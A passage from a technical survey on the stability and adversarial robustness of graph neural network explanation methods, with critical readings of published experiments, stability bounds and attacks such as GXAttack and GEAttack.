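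Kosan and colleagues also found that the quality of GNNExplainer's explanations, measured by how often the explanation alone led to the same label, hardly varied between runs. They conclude that a prediction can have several explanations of similar quality. In the nitrobenzene with two nitro groups, one run might mark the first group and another the second, and both would be partly right. Low overlap between runs is therefore a reason not to treat one run's result as the whole explanation, but it does not prove that the result is wrong.

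*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* reports similar results for Tree-Grid. Over five runs, the sets of top-six edges differed from one another by an average of 4.39 edges for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. Adding a penalty that keeps the model's representation of the explanation close to its representation of the full graph reduced these averages to 2.13 and 0.13.

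Three runs can reveal a large instability but can't measure it precisely. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) reran its explainer with three seeds on 20 graphs from each dataset, and warns that the resulting standard deviations give only an order of magnitude. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs ranges from about half to six times the measured value. With ten runs, it narrows to about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value.

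### Retraining the model

Sahoo and Mishra (2026) measured how much the explanations from their method, GRAFT, change when the model is retrained. GRAFT explains a whole class instead of a single prediction. It picks ten varied nodes from the class and scores their features with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. It then averages the scores over the ten nodes and returns the top 20 features. Sahoo and Mishra trained four architectures five times each on 13 datasets, varying the initial weights and the data split, and compared the resulting feature lists.

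The overlaps ranged from almost none to complete. On the citation network Cora, the average Jaccard index was 0.90 for a GCN and 0.21 for a GIN. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, it was 0.04 for a GCN and 1.00 for a GIN.

The perfect score is misleading. When the researchers gave the GIN only those 20 features, its accuracy was 0.200 in every run, which is what a model that always gives the same answer would get on five equally weighted classes. The cause is unclear, but the gradients may all have been zero, so that sorting the tied features returned the same 20 each time. A baseline that listed the most common features in each class also scored 1.00, without using the model.

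The feature list also depends on which nodes are chosen. Sahoo and Mishra kept the trained GCN fixed and picked ten nodes at random instead of by GRAFT's rule. Repeated draws gave feature lists that overlapped by only 0.19 on Cora and 0.12 on CiteSeer, another citation network. GRAFT's rule always picks the same nodes from a given model, so its overlap is 1.00 by construction. This makes the list reproducible, but other reasonable choices of nodes would still have produced very different lists.

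Run-to-run variation can also look like a difference between models. On Proteins, Kosan and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's explanations of a GCN and a GIN overlapped by 0.28, the same as those from two runs on the same GCN, so the low overlap between the architectures doesn't show that they use different evidence. RCExplainer's explanations overlapped by 0.88 between runs and 0.41 between the two architectures, so they do seem to depend on the model.

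Retraining a model on noisy labels also tests the stability of its explanations. In *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise*, Zhong, Jiang and Mottin (2023) altered 25% of the training labels in the larger MUTAG dataset. A GCN's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 76.8%, while GNNExplainer's Fid+ fell from 0.375 to 0.142. They conclude that label noise can badly damage a model's explanations even when it has little effect on the model itself.

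But noisy labels also made the models less confident, as their example predictions show, and Fid+ measures a fall in probability. A probability of 0.60 has less room to fall than one of 0.95, even if the explanation is equally good. Fid− fell by 66% in the same experiment, which would normally count as an improvement. Zhong and colleagues reject Fid− as a measure of robustness for this reason, but the same objection applies to Fid+. Comparing the masks before and after retraining would have shown more directly whether the explanations had changed.

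### Changing the graph slightly

To measure the third source of variation, Kosan and colleagues connected random pairs of nodes and checked how much the new explanation overlapped with the original. The added edges changed the explanations from every explainer. PGExplainer and RCExplainer, which learn from many graphs, were more stable than GNNExplainer, which fits each graph separately. Explanations were least stable on IMDB-B, whose graphs are dense. GNNExplainer's explanations change even when the graph does not, so its overlap after adding edges needs to be compared with its overlap between runs on the same graph.

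An added edge may also change the model's reasons without changing its label. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, use changes that avoid this problem, such as renumbering the nodes. A GNN gives the same prediction whatever order the nodes come in, so each importance score should simply move with its node. If $e(G)$ is the explanation of graph $G$ and $\pi$ is one of the possible renumberings $\Pi$, their score is

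$$\text{Equiv}(e, G) = \frac{1}{|\Pi|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \cos\big(e(\pi G),\; \pi\, e(G)\big),$$

where cos is the cosine similarity between two lists of scores. A perfect explainer gets 1. Nitrobenzene's nine atoms have 362,880 possible orders, and larger graphs have far too many to try, so in practice an evaluator samples some at random. A score below 1 is clearly the explainer's fault, because nothing about the molecule or the prediction has changed.

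### Explaining the explanation again

A self-explainable GNN's explanation is itself a graph, so an evaluator can also feed it back into the model and check whether the model gives the same explanation again. If it doesn't, the explanation is self-inconsistent. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures self-inconsistency as the average absolute difference between the edge weights from the first and second passes.

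They trace the problem to message passing. The extractor scores an edge from the representations of its two endpoints, which depend on messages from their neighbours. The first mask weakens many of those messages in the second pass, so some scores change even though the model's parameters stay the same. On BA-2Motifs, the scores that changed were mostly those of edges outside the true motif.

Tai and colleagues suggest that a model learns to recognise some edges as important, and others as unimportant, regardless of what surrounds them, and that the scores of the remaining edges depend mainly on their neighbours. To test this, they compared the change in each edge's score with the average change among its neighbours. In one model, SMGNN, the two were more closely correlated outside the motif than inside it. A stronger penalty on the size of explanations made the motif edges sensitive to their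 neighbours too. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from around 95–97% to 81%. These results fit the hypothesis but come from one model on one artificial dataset.

Their remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of any edge that changes between passes. If $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are the edge's two scores, the corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big),$$

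where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an N–O bond scores 0.9 both times, while a ring bond falls from 0.6 to 0.2. With $\eta = 1$, the N–O bond keeps its score and the ring bond drops to $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$.

This improved agreement with the known answer, measured by AUROC, in all 16 combinations of four self-explainable GNN types and four datasets, and took about 5% more computation. The largest gain was from 83.5% to 87.4%, for a graph attention network (GAT) on Benzene. Several gains were tiny, such as 99.0% to 99.1% for GSAT on Mutagenicity. Faithfulness did not always improve. For the GAT on Mutagenicity, Fid− got worse, rising from 0.37% to 1.22%.

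A self-consistent explanation can still be useless. In the earlier example of red and blue nodes, the model marks the irrelevant green node as its explanation, then marks it again when given that node alone.

### Four measures of reliability

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, defined four properties of an explanation and tried to prove limits on how badly an explainer can violate them. The explanation $E_u$ for a node $u$ marks some of the node's features, some of its edges, or both. They create a set $\mathcal{K}$ of altered copies of $u$ by adding noise to its features and occasionally rewiring its edges.

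Unfaithfulness is the average distance between the model's predictions with and without the unmarked parts:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|} \sum_{u' \in \mathcal{K}} \big\lVert f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'})) \big\rVert_2.$$

Here $G_{u'}$ is the graph around a copy $u'$, and $t$ removes the node's unmarked features and edges. This measure resembles Fid−, but it counts changes in every class and covers the altered copies as well as the original. If the probabilities move from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.85 and 0.15, the distance is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.07$.

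Instability is the distance $\mathcal{D}(E_u, E_{u'})$ between a node's explanation and that of an altered copy with the same prediction. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju measure this distance as a normalised sum of absolute differences. For masks of 0s and 1s, this is naturally read as the share of entries that differ.

The other two measures test whether an explanation reveals a model's bias. For counterfactual fairness, the evaluator changes only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and compares the explanations before and after. By the paper's definition, the explanation should change in proportion to the prediction. But the score the researchers report, counterfactual fairness mismatch, is only the distance between the two explanations, so it penalises an explainer that correctly gives a different reason when a biased model changes its decision.

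Group fairness is measured by statistical parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of the copies in one age group and 50% in another, a gap of 0.20. Given only what the explanation marks, it approves 60% and 55%, a gap of 0.05. The group fairness mismatch is the difference between these gaps, 0.15, so the explanation hides most of the bias. Because the copies all come from one node, the gaps measure bias around one person, not across the whole population.

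### Lipschitz constants and unfaithfulness

The proofs rely on Lipschitz constants. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $C$ if its output never moves more than $C$ times as far as its input:

$$\lVert g(x) - g(y) \rVert \le C\,\lVert x - y \rVert \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

The function $3x$ has a constant of 3, and softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, has a constant of 1. The constant of a weight matrix is its norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants, so multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a bound for the whole network.

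Theorem 1 applies this to unfaithfulness:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|} \sum_{u' \in \mathcal{K}} \big\lVert f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'})) \big\rVert_2 \;\le\; \gamma\, \frac{1 + |\mathcal{K}|}{|\mathcal{K}|}\, \lVert \Delta \rVert_2.$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the product of the layers' constants, and $\Delta$ is what the explanation leaves out. For a feature explanation, $\Delta$ contains the node's unmarked features. For an edge explanation, $\Delta$ is the change in what the node receives from its neighbours.

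Suppose a two-class model has one message-passing layer, the weights on the node's own features have norm 3, and the classifier's weights have norm 2. The softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 and the softplus has one of 1, so $\gamma = 0.5 \times 2 \times 1 \times 3 = 3$. If the unmarked features have a total length of 0.1 and there are ten copies, unfaithfulness is at most $3 \times 1.1 \times 0.1 = 0.33$. If they have a length of 0.5, the bound is 1.65, which is useless because two lists of probabilities are always at most $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart.

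### Bounds on instability

For plain gradients, the proof uses the gradient of the training loss. In a model with one message-passing layer, this is a product of the prediction error $\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}_u$, the classifier's weights $W_{fc}$, the layer's weights $W_a$ on the node's own features, and a sigmoid term that depends on those features. If the prediction stays the same, a small change in the features affects only the sigmoid term. This gives

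$$\lVert \nabla_{x_{u'}} f - \nabla_{x_u} f \rVert \le \gamma_3 \lVert x_{u'} - x_u \rVert, \qquad \gamma_3 = \lVert \mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}_u \rVert\, \lVert W_{fc} \rVert\, \lVert W_a \rVert\, \lVert W_a^{T} \rVert.$$

Suppose there is one feature, the error is 0.1, $W_{fc} = 2$ and $W_a = 3$. Then $\gamma_3 = 0.1 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 = 1.8$, so if the feature moves from 0 to 0.1, the gradient can change by at most 0.18. If the neighbours contribute nothing, the gradient rises from 0.30 to about 0.345, a change of 0.045. The bound is four times too large because the proof uses a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the sigmoid, and the true constant is 1/4.

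Halving both weights cuts the bound by a factor of eight, to 0.0225. This is one reason to expect that training a model to be less sensitive would make its explanations more stable. But the gradient also shrinks, from 0.30 to 0.075. The change is now about 7.5% of the gradient instead of 15%, so relative stability has only doubled. The relative change matters to a user who sees only the top-ranked features.

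GraphMASK scores an edge between $u$ and $v$ from the joined representations of its endpoints, $q^{l}_{u,v}$ at layer $l$. Its bound is

$$\lVert z^{l}_{u',v} - z^{l}_{u,v} \rVert_2 \le \gamma_4^{l}\, \lVert q^{l}_{u',v} - q^{l}_{u,v} \rVert_2,$$

where $z$ is the edge's score and $\gamma_4^{l}$ depends on the weights of the small network that sets GraphMASK's gates. The explanation can therefore change a great deal if either that network or the GNN's representations are very sensitive. The bound also applies to the score before GraphMASK turns it into a decision to keep or drop the edge. A tiny change near the cutoff can still reverse the decision.

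For GraphLIME, the bound on the change in a feature's importance $\beta_k$ is

$$\lVert \beta'_k - \beta_k \rVert_F \le \gamma_2 \cdot \text{tr}\left(\left(\frac{1}{\mathbf{e}^{T} W^{-1} \mathbf{e}}\right)^{-1} - I\right),$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is a list of 1s, tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and $\gamma_2$ does not depend on the noise. The matrix $W$ records how the noise changes the similarity between each pair of nodes.

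This formula cannot be right in general. With two nodes, $W$ has 1s on its diagonal and $a$ elsewhere, and the trace is $2(1-a)/(1+a)$. Noise that pushes the nodes' feature values apart makes $a$ less than 1 and the trace positive (about 0.05 when $a = 0.95$). But noise that brings the values closer together makes $a$ greater than 1, and the trace is then negative, so it cannot be an upper limit on a distance. The analysis also leaves out GraphLIME's sparsity penalty, so it does not cover cases in which the method switches between two words that always appear together.

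The bounds on counterfactual fairness mismatch reuse these three results, with the change in the sensitive attribute set to 1. The bound on group fairness mismatch is simpler. If hiding the unmarked parts changes the model's decision for 4% of one group and 3% of the other, the gap between the groups can change by at most 7 percentage points. The published proof invalidly equates two upper bounds, but the result follows directly from the triangle inequality.

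### What an upper bound establishes

A valid Lipschitz bound covers every input change of a given size, including the worst one an attacker could find, whereas a random-noise test covers only the changes tested. But the bound is only an upper limit, and the explanation may change much less than it allows, as in the gradient example. A high bound therefore does not show that an explainer is unstable. If one explainer has a lower bound than another, it may be more stable, or its bound may just be closer to the true maximum.

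A guarantee also holds only under its assumptions. The proof for plain gradients drops the contribution of the neighbours, so it covers changes to a node's features but not rewired edges, which the definition of instability also includes. The proof of Theorem 1 replaces the total length of the copies' unmarked features with the length of their sum, which can be smaller. The two are almost equal when the noise is tiny, but the experiments used larger noise, with a standard deviation of 1 on about a tenth of the features.

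Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju checked their bounds on one dataset, a graph of 1,000 customers of a German bank, and reported no violations. Ranking the methods by their bounds on unfaithfulness gave roughly the same order as ranking them by measured unfaithfulness, with a correlation of 0.72. These results are encouraging for Theorem 1, but a check on one graph doesn't fix the gap in its proof.

An explainer can be stable without using the model at all, so even a perfect bound on instability would not show that its explanations are correct.

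### Tests on nine datasets

The measurements are more informative than the bounds. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju tested seven explainers and two random baselines on graphs of bank customers, criminal defendants, credit card holders, scientific papers and molecules. One baseline marks random edges and the other marks random features. The researchers kept the top 25% of features or edges. The table shows results for the credit-default graph (30,000 people) and ogbn-arxiv (169,343 computer science papers). Lower scores are better.

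| Method | Credit default, unfaithfulness | Credit default, instability | ogbn-arxiv, unfaithfulness | ogbn-arxiv, instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.098 | 0.426 | 0.529 | 0.375 |
| Random edges | 0.020 | 0.376 | 0.431 | 0.378 |
| Gradient | 0.092 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.359 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.528 | 0.372 |
| GraphLIME | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.374 |
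| PGMExplainer | 0.283 | 0.156 | 0.413 | 0.270 |
| GraphMASK | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.586 | 0.125 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.021 | 0.375 | 0.430 | 0.376 |
| PGExplainer | 0.028 | 0.364 | 0.338 | 0.381 |

GraphMASK is the most stable method on both datasets. It is also the most faithful on the credit graph, but on ogbn-arxiv it is the least faithful, worse than either random baseline. An evaluator who looked only at stability would still recommend it for both. Its gates on ogbn-arxiv probably respond too little to the individual paper, which would make its masks consistent but uninformative. GraphMASK is also unstable on Cora and PubMed, where its instability was 0.600 and 0.742, far above the random baselines.

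GNNExplainer's unfaithfulness on the credit graph is very low, at 0.021, but random edges score 0.020, and the difference is no larger than the standard error. On all eight node-classification datasets, the two scores differ by at most 0.005, and usually by much less. Removing some of a node's edges may have had little effect on these models' predictions, in which case almost any choice of edges would look faithful.

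The baseline also has to match the type of explanation. GraphLIME marks features, so its score of 0.038 on the credit graph should be compared with the score for random features (0.098), not the score for random edges, which is better than GraphLIME's. GraphLIME does much better than random features, plain gradients (0.092) do slightly better, and integrated gradients (0.147) do worse. Among methods that mark only edges, GraphMASK beats random edges and PGExplainer does not.

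Instability also has a chance level. Two unrelated masks that each keep 25% of their entries disagree on $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 37.5\%$ of them on average. On five of the eight node-classification datasets, random edges score between 0.375 and 0.378, and GNNExplainer scores between 0.374 and 0.377. GNNExplainer's explanations of a node and of a slightly altered copy were therefore about as different as two random masks on those datasets.

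Because GNNExplainer starts from random values, its explanations might have differed as much even if the input had not been altered. The fairness results suggest this too. Changing only one sensitive attribute gave distances of 0.359 to 0.366 on the three datasets with such an attribute, nearly as large as those for the noisier copies. Rerunning the explainer on an unchanged node would have settled the question, but Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju report no such control. Poor settings could also have caused the differences, since GNNExplainer's overlap between runs was well above chance in tests by Kosan and colleagues.

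The fairness scores largely follow unfaithfulness and instability. Across methods and datasets, group fairness mismatch correlated with unfaithfulness at 0.87, and counterfactual fairness mismatch correlated with instability at 0.85. Both correlations are to be expected, because marked parts that reproduce the model's predictions also reproduce its gap between groups, and changing a sensitive attribute is one kind of change to a node's features. Random edges again did well on the credit graph, with a group fairness mismatch of 0.017. Only GraphMASK did better, at 0.010. A low mismatch is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would expose a biased model, unless it is clearly lower than the mismatch for random edges or features.

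## Testing explanations against deliberate changes to the graph

Random changes show how an explainer behaves on typical alterations of a graph, but they can easily miss the worst ones. Nitrobenzene has nine atoms and therefore 36 pairs of atoms. If the two N–O bonds must stay, an attacker can add or delete a bond at any two of the other 34 pairs, which gives 561 combinations. Suppose five of them overturn the explanation. An attacker needs to find only one of the five, but an evaluator who tried 50 combinations at random would miss all five about 64% of the time, and a single hit would barely change the average.

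On a molecule this small, the evaluator could try all 561. A graph with 300 nodes has about a billion combinations of two flips, and most are too far from any given node to affect its prediction, so finding the damaging ones requires a directed search.

### Threat models

A threat model states what an attacker wants and knows, and how much they may change. Li, Pang and colleagues give the example of a social network whose GNN flags a user as malicious. A reasonable explanation would point to the user's malicious contacts. An attacker then links the user to some ordinary people. The GNN still flags the user, but the explainer now points to the ordinary people, and the platform may flag them too.

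This is an attack on the explanation because the predicted label must stay the same. If the label changed, the explanation ought to change as well. GEAttack, from *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (Fan, Jin and colleagues, 2021), does change the prediction, and tries to hide the edges that caused the change from the explainer. The table compares GEAttack with the two attacks from 2024 that preserve the label, including GXAttack, by Li, Geisler and colleagues.

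| | Li, Pang and colleagues | GXAttack | GEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Replace the marked edges | Change the edge scores | Change the label and hide the added edges |
| Knowledge of the explainer | Its loss function and the edges it marked | Everything | Everything |
| Budget | For example, 2 flips in a molecule | At most 15 flips | As many added edges as the target node already has |
| Predicted label | Must stay the same | Should stay the same | Must change |

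How realistic these budgets are depends on the graph. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions that a real adversary may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges. Fan and colleagues let their attacker only add edges, because creating fake connections on a social network is much easier than removing other people's. Adding a bond to a molecule makes a different substance, often an impossible one, so an attack on molecular explanations is better understood as a stress test than as a security threat.

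### Replacing the marked edges

Let $E$ be the edges of the original graph and $E_S$ the $k$ edges that the explainer marks. Let $\tilde{E}$ and $\tilde{E}_S$ be the corresponding sets after the attack. Li, Pang and colleagues look for the altered graph $\tilde{G}$ that removes as many of the original edges as possible from the explanation:

$$\max_{\tilde{E}} \; |E_S \setminus \tilde{E}_S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_S \subseteq \tilde{E}, \quad |E \,\triangle\, \tilde{E}| \le \xi, \quad \Lambda(G, \tilde{G}) < \tau, \quad f(\tilde{G}) = y.$$

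The first constraint keeps the originally marked edges in the graph. Without it, the attacker could delete them, and even a perfect explainer would have to give a different answer. The second limits the number of flipped edges to the budget $\xi$. The third keeps the distribution of edges per node almost the same, so that the changes are hard to notice. The last keeps the model's prediction correct.

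Li, Pang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They therefore approximate it in two ways, both of which score the edges an attacker could delete or add.

The loss-based attack holds the weights of the marked edges fixed and learns two masks. The first covers the existing edges and minimizes the explainer's loss, so its highest weights identify the edges that best support the prediction, which are candidates for deletion. The second covers the missing edges and maximizes the loss to identify candidates for addition. The attacker then tries each split of the budget between deletions and additions, discards graphs that break a constraint, and keeps the one whose explanation differs most from the original.

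The deduction-based attack imitates the explainer's training, which raises an edge's weight as long as this lowers the loss. The attacker therefore compares the loss when the marked edges have high weights with the loss when their weights are zero. A large difference means that the explainer will probably keep them. The attacker deletes edges that make the difference larger and adds edges that make it smaller, until giving the marked edges high weights no longer lowers the loss. To make this practical, the method assumes that all the marked edges share one weight throughout training.

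The attacker needs to run the GNN to calculate these losses and query the explainer to choose the best graph, but does not need to know how the explainer works internally.

Li, Pang and colleagues attacked explanations of correct predictions by a GCN. The table shows, for two datasets, the percentage of originally marked edges that dropped out of the explanation. The attack was allowed up to ten flips on OGBN-Products, a network of products that Amazon customers buy together, and up to two on MUTAG.

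| Dataset and explainer | Random flips | Loss-based attack | Deduction-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GNNExplainer | 34.6 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| MUTAG, PGExplainer | 44.7 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| MUTAG, GSAT | 26.1 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| OGBN-Products, GNNExplainer | 21.1 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| OGBN-Products, PGExplainer | 7.7 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| OGBN-Products, GSAT | 11.9 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

The headline result, that altering two edges can change 70% of an explanation, comes from GSAT on MUTAG, where two random flips changed 26%. For PGExplainer on the same molecules, random flips changed 45%, so the directed search added only about 20 percentage points. The results for random flips include any variation between two runs of an explainer on an unchanged graph, which can be large for GNNExplainer. Each attack's score is also the best from several ways of dividing the budget, and taking the best of several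 noisy results raises the score even if none of the changes matters.

These doubts are less serious for OGBN-Products, where random flips changed 8% of PGExplainer's marked edges and the attack changed 36%. Another baseline deleted the unmarked edges with the highest mask weights. It usually did little better than random flips, and on OGBN-Products it did worse, so an edge's importance in the original explanation poorly predicts how much deleting it will change that explanation.

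The altered graphs also changed the output of explainers that the attack had not targeted. On MUTAG, the deduction-based attack replaced 53.5% of the edges marked by a plain gradient method, compared with 17.7% for random flips. For GEM, which trains a network to generate explanations, the figures were 39.5% and 11.4%.

An attacker who does not know the explainer's loss can use a generic one instead. On MUTAG, this attack still changed 47.5% of the edges GSAT marked. For PGExplainer it changed 49.0%, barely more than random flips did. Knowing the loss therefore accounts for much of the attack's advantage in some cases and little in others.

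### Changing the edge scores: GXAttack

Li, Geisler and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who knows everything about the GNN and the explainer. They relax each possible edge flip to a probability and adjust the probabilities by gradient ascent on

$$\sum_{c} P(c \mid G)\, \ln P(c \mid \hat{G}) \;+\; \beta\,\big(1 - \cos(M, \hat{M})\big),$$

where $\hat{G}$ is the altered graph and $M$ and $\hat{M}$ are the explainer's edge scores before and after the attack. The first part rewards keeping the class probabilities close to the original ones. The second rewards making the two sets of scores point in different directions. At the end, the attacker draws actual flips from the learned probabilities.

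The attack targeted PGExplainer on the seven ShapeGGen datasets described earlier. On the second dataset, which has 299 nodes and house-shaped motifs, explanation accuracy (the Jaccard score against the planted answer) was 0.641 before any change. The table shows the results under the attack and two random baselines.

| Change to the graph | Edge changes | Accuracy afterwards | Cosine similarity of scores | Labels changed | Average shift in probability |
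|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GXAttack | 5.6 | 0.375 | 0.975 | 0.2% | 0.140 |
| Random flips | 15 | 0.638 | 0.945 | 1.1% | 0.009 |
| Random rewiring near the node | 16 | 0.045 | 0.941 | 19.9% | 0.210 |

GXAttack lowered accuracy by 0.27 with about a third as many changes as the random flips, which had almost no effect. Across all seven datasets, the attack lowered accuracy by 0.09 to 0.27.

But the random flips are a weak comparison, because they apparently fall anywhere in the graph. At this dataset's average of 3.2 edges per node, only about 3% of the 44,551 pairs of nodes include a given target or one of its neighbours. Fifteen flips would therefore hit fewer than one of these pairs on average, and the tiny shift in probability suggests that they mostly missed. Random rewiring near the node damaged accuracy far more than GXAttack did, but it also changed a fifth of the labels, which the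 rules of the attack forbid. A fair baseline would use five or six random flips close to the target and count only the nodes that kept their labels.

The cosine similarities are harder to interpret. The attack was designed to reduce them, yet the edge scores stayed more similar under the attack (0.975) than under random flips (0.945), and the same was true on six of the seven datasets. One possible reason is that the measure compares whole tables of edge scores, so the few edges around a planted house have little effect on it. Li, Geisler and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity does not reliably show whether an attack succeeded. This is partly why they left out real datasets, where there is no known answer and they would have had little else to measure.

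Changing $\beta$, which scales the reward for changing the explanation, from 0.000001 to 10 also made almost no difference to the results. That reward therefore probably does not cause the attack's damage.

Li, Geisler and colleagues also tested the altered graphs on other explainers, including one that marks edges at random. The random explainer's accuracy fell too, which casts doubt on what the fall in accuracy measures. In the run they report on the same dataset, it fell by 44%, from 0.170 to 0.096, compared with 46% for PGExplainer (from 0.648 to 0.347) and 44% for GNNExplainer (from 0.711 to 0.397). On the other five datasets in this comparison, the random explainer's accuracy fell by 21% to 35%, and PGExplainer's by 30% to 37%.

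An attacker cannot fool an explainer that ignores the model, so the attack must have made the planted answer harder to match. There are two likely ways this could have happened. GXAttack has no rule protecting the original explanation or the planted houses, so it may delete edges that the score still counts as part of the correct answer. Added edges can also bring more of the background into the node's neighbourhood, which lowers the best possible score under the 25% rule described earlier. With a six-edge house in a neighbourhood of 20 edges, a perfect ranking scores $5/6$, but it scores only $6/10$ if new connections enlarge the neighbourhood to 40 edges.

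PGExplainer's accuracy fell further than the random explainer's on most of the datasets, so the attack may still have misled it. But the drop from 0.641 to 0.375 overstates how much the attack misled it. Protecting the marked edges, as Li, Pang and colleagues do, and reporting the best possible score on each altered graph would remove most of the ambiguity.

GXAttack was less effective on nodes with many edges and on nodes that the GCN classified with a probability of at least 0.9. Both groups also had less accurate explanations before the attack, so their accuracy had less room to fall. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports that nodes with many edges are also more resistant to attacks that target predictions instead of explanations.

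### Hiding an attack on the prediction: GEAttack

Fan and colleagues started from the idea that if a few fake edges have changed a prediction, a good explainer should mark them so that an inspector could find them. To test this, they attacked a GCN with Nettack, an established method for changing predictions, and ran GNNExplainer on the results. They scored its ranking of the edges by NDCG, which is 1 when all the fake edges come first. The score was around 0.4 for nodes with few edges, which they took as a sign that the explainer could help detect tampering.

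GEAttack is designed to evade this inspection. Its objective adds the model's loss on the attacker's chosen label to the total mask weight that GNNExplainer would give to the fake edges. An inner loop simulates several steps of the explainer's training, and an outer loop uses the result to pick one edge to add. The attacker repeats this until it has added the maximum number of edges allowed.

GEAttack changed the label of every target node on all three datasets. On CiteSeer its NDCG was 0.36, where a lower score means the attack is harder to detect. A similar gradient-based attack that isn't designed to avoid detection scored 0.47, but Nettack, which isn't designed to avoid it either, scored 0.38. On Cora, GEAttack and Nettack scored almost the same. GEAttack was clearly harder to detect than Nettack only on the third dataset, ACM (0.24 against 0.47).

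Edges added at random scored 0.39 on CiteSeer, although they changed the label only about half the time. GNNExplainer thus ranked Nettack's edges no higher than random ones, so this result only weakly supports using it as a detector.

Even so, this kind of attack has one advantage as a test. We know the fake edges changed the label, because the model gives its original answer without them. An explainer that leaves them all out has therefore missed something that caused the change. When an attack preserves the label, nobody knows in advance what the new explanation should be.

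*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) includes in its explanations edges that an attack would add. In the paper's example, a model approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the model rejects her. Adding one plausible connection flips the decision, while deleting edges only reduces her connections further. Explainers that mark only existing edges therefore cannot show that she was rejected for having too few connections. The method also penalises additions that greatly change the number of connections or the local clustering, which would be a sensible constraint on attacks too.

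*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) shows that explanations can help an attacker copy a model. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) proposes a defence, with a guarantee, against attacks that alter the graph.

### Is the explainer unstable, or the model?

Both attacks from 2024 led their designers to conclude that explainers are fragile. But the model may have reached the same label for a different reason, which the explainer correctly reported. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, had already raised this objection to similar attacks on text models. They point out that an unchanged label is very weak evidence that the model's reasoning is unchanged. With two classes, even a model that reasoned at random would keep its label half the time.

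To show that this happens in practice, they built a model in two parts. The first selects 20% of the words in a film review, and the second sees only those words and decides whether the review is positive. They then replaced up to 10% of the words with synonyms, keeping the predicted label the same but making the selection as different as possible. In 32% of the reviews, they found a version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection, even counting synonyms as identical. With 20% of the words replaced, the figure was 51%.

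In these cases the second part of the model was certainly using different information, so an explanation that stayed the same would have been wrong. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in an ordinary GNN. A model that must choose a few words may switch between equally good choices more readily than one that uses the whole input.

GXAttack left the predicted label unchanged but moved the predicted probability by 0.14 on average, enough to take a prediction from 0.90 to 0.76. Li, Geisler and colleagues hypothesise that small changes which preserve the prediction very likely preserve the essence of what the model learned, but they do not test this.

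Li, Pang and colleagues present their transfer results as evidence that the attack works against many explainers. The results also suggest that at least part of the instability comes from the model. On MUTAG, the attack replaced more than half of the edges marked by the gradient method. A plain gradient involves no random choices and no training of its own, so when it changes, the model's sensitivity to its input has changed. This evidence is not conclusive, because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes and can shift while the model still depends on the same bonds.

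Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They therefore compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's internal representation. If $e_x$ is the explanation of input $x$ and $\mathcal{L}_x$ is its representation in a hidden layer, their measure of instability is

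$$\text{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \big\rVert_p}{\max\left(\big\lVert (\mathcal{L}_x - \mathcal{L}_{x'})/\mathcal{L}_x \big\rVert_p,\; \epsilon_{\min}\right)},$$

where $x'$ ranges over slightly altered inputs with the same predicted label, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. If the explanation changes by 50% while the representation changes by 5%, the ratio is 10, and the explainer looks unreliable. If both change by 50%, the ratio is 1. A second version divides by the change in the model's scores before the softmax, for evaluators who cannot see inside the model.

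Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues tested these measures on tabular data about bank customers, criminal defendants and workers, not on graphs. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable method on the two measures that use the model's behaviour.

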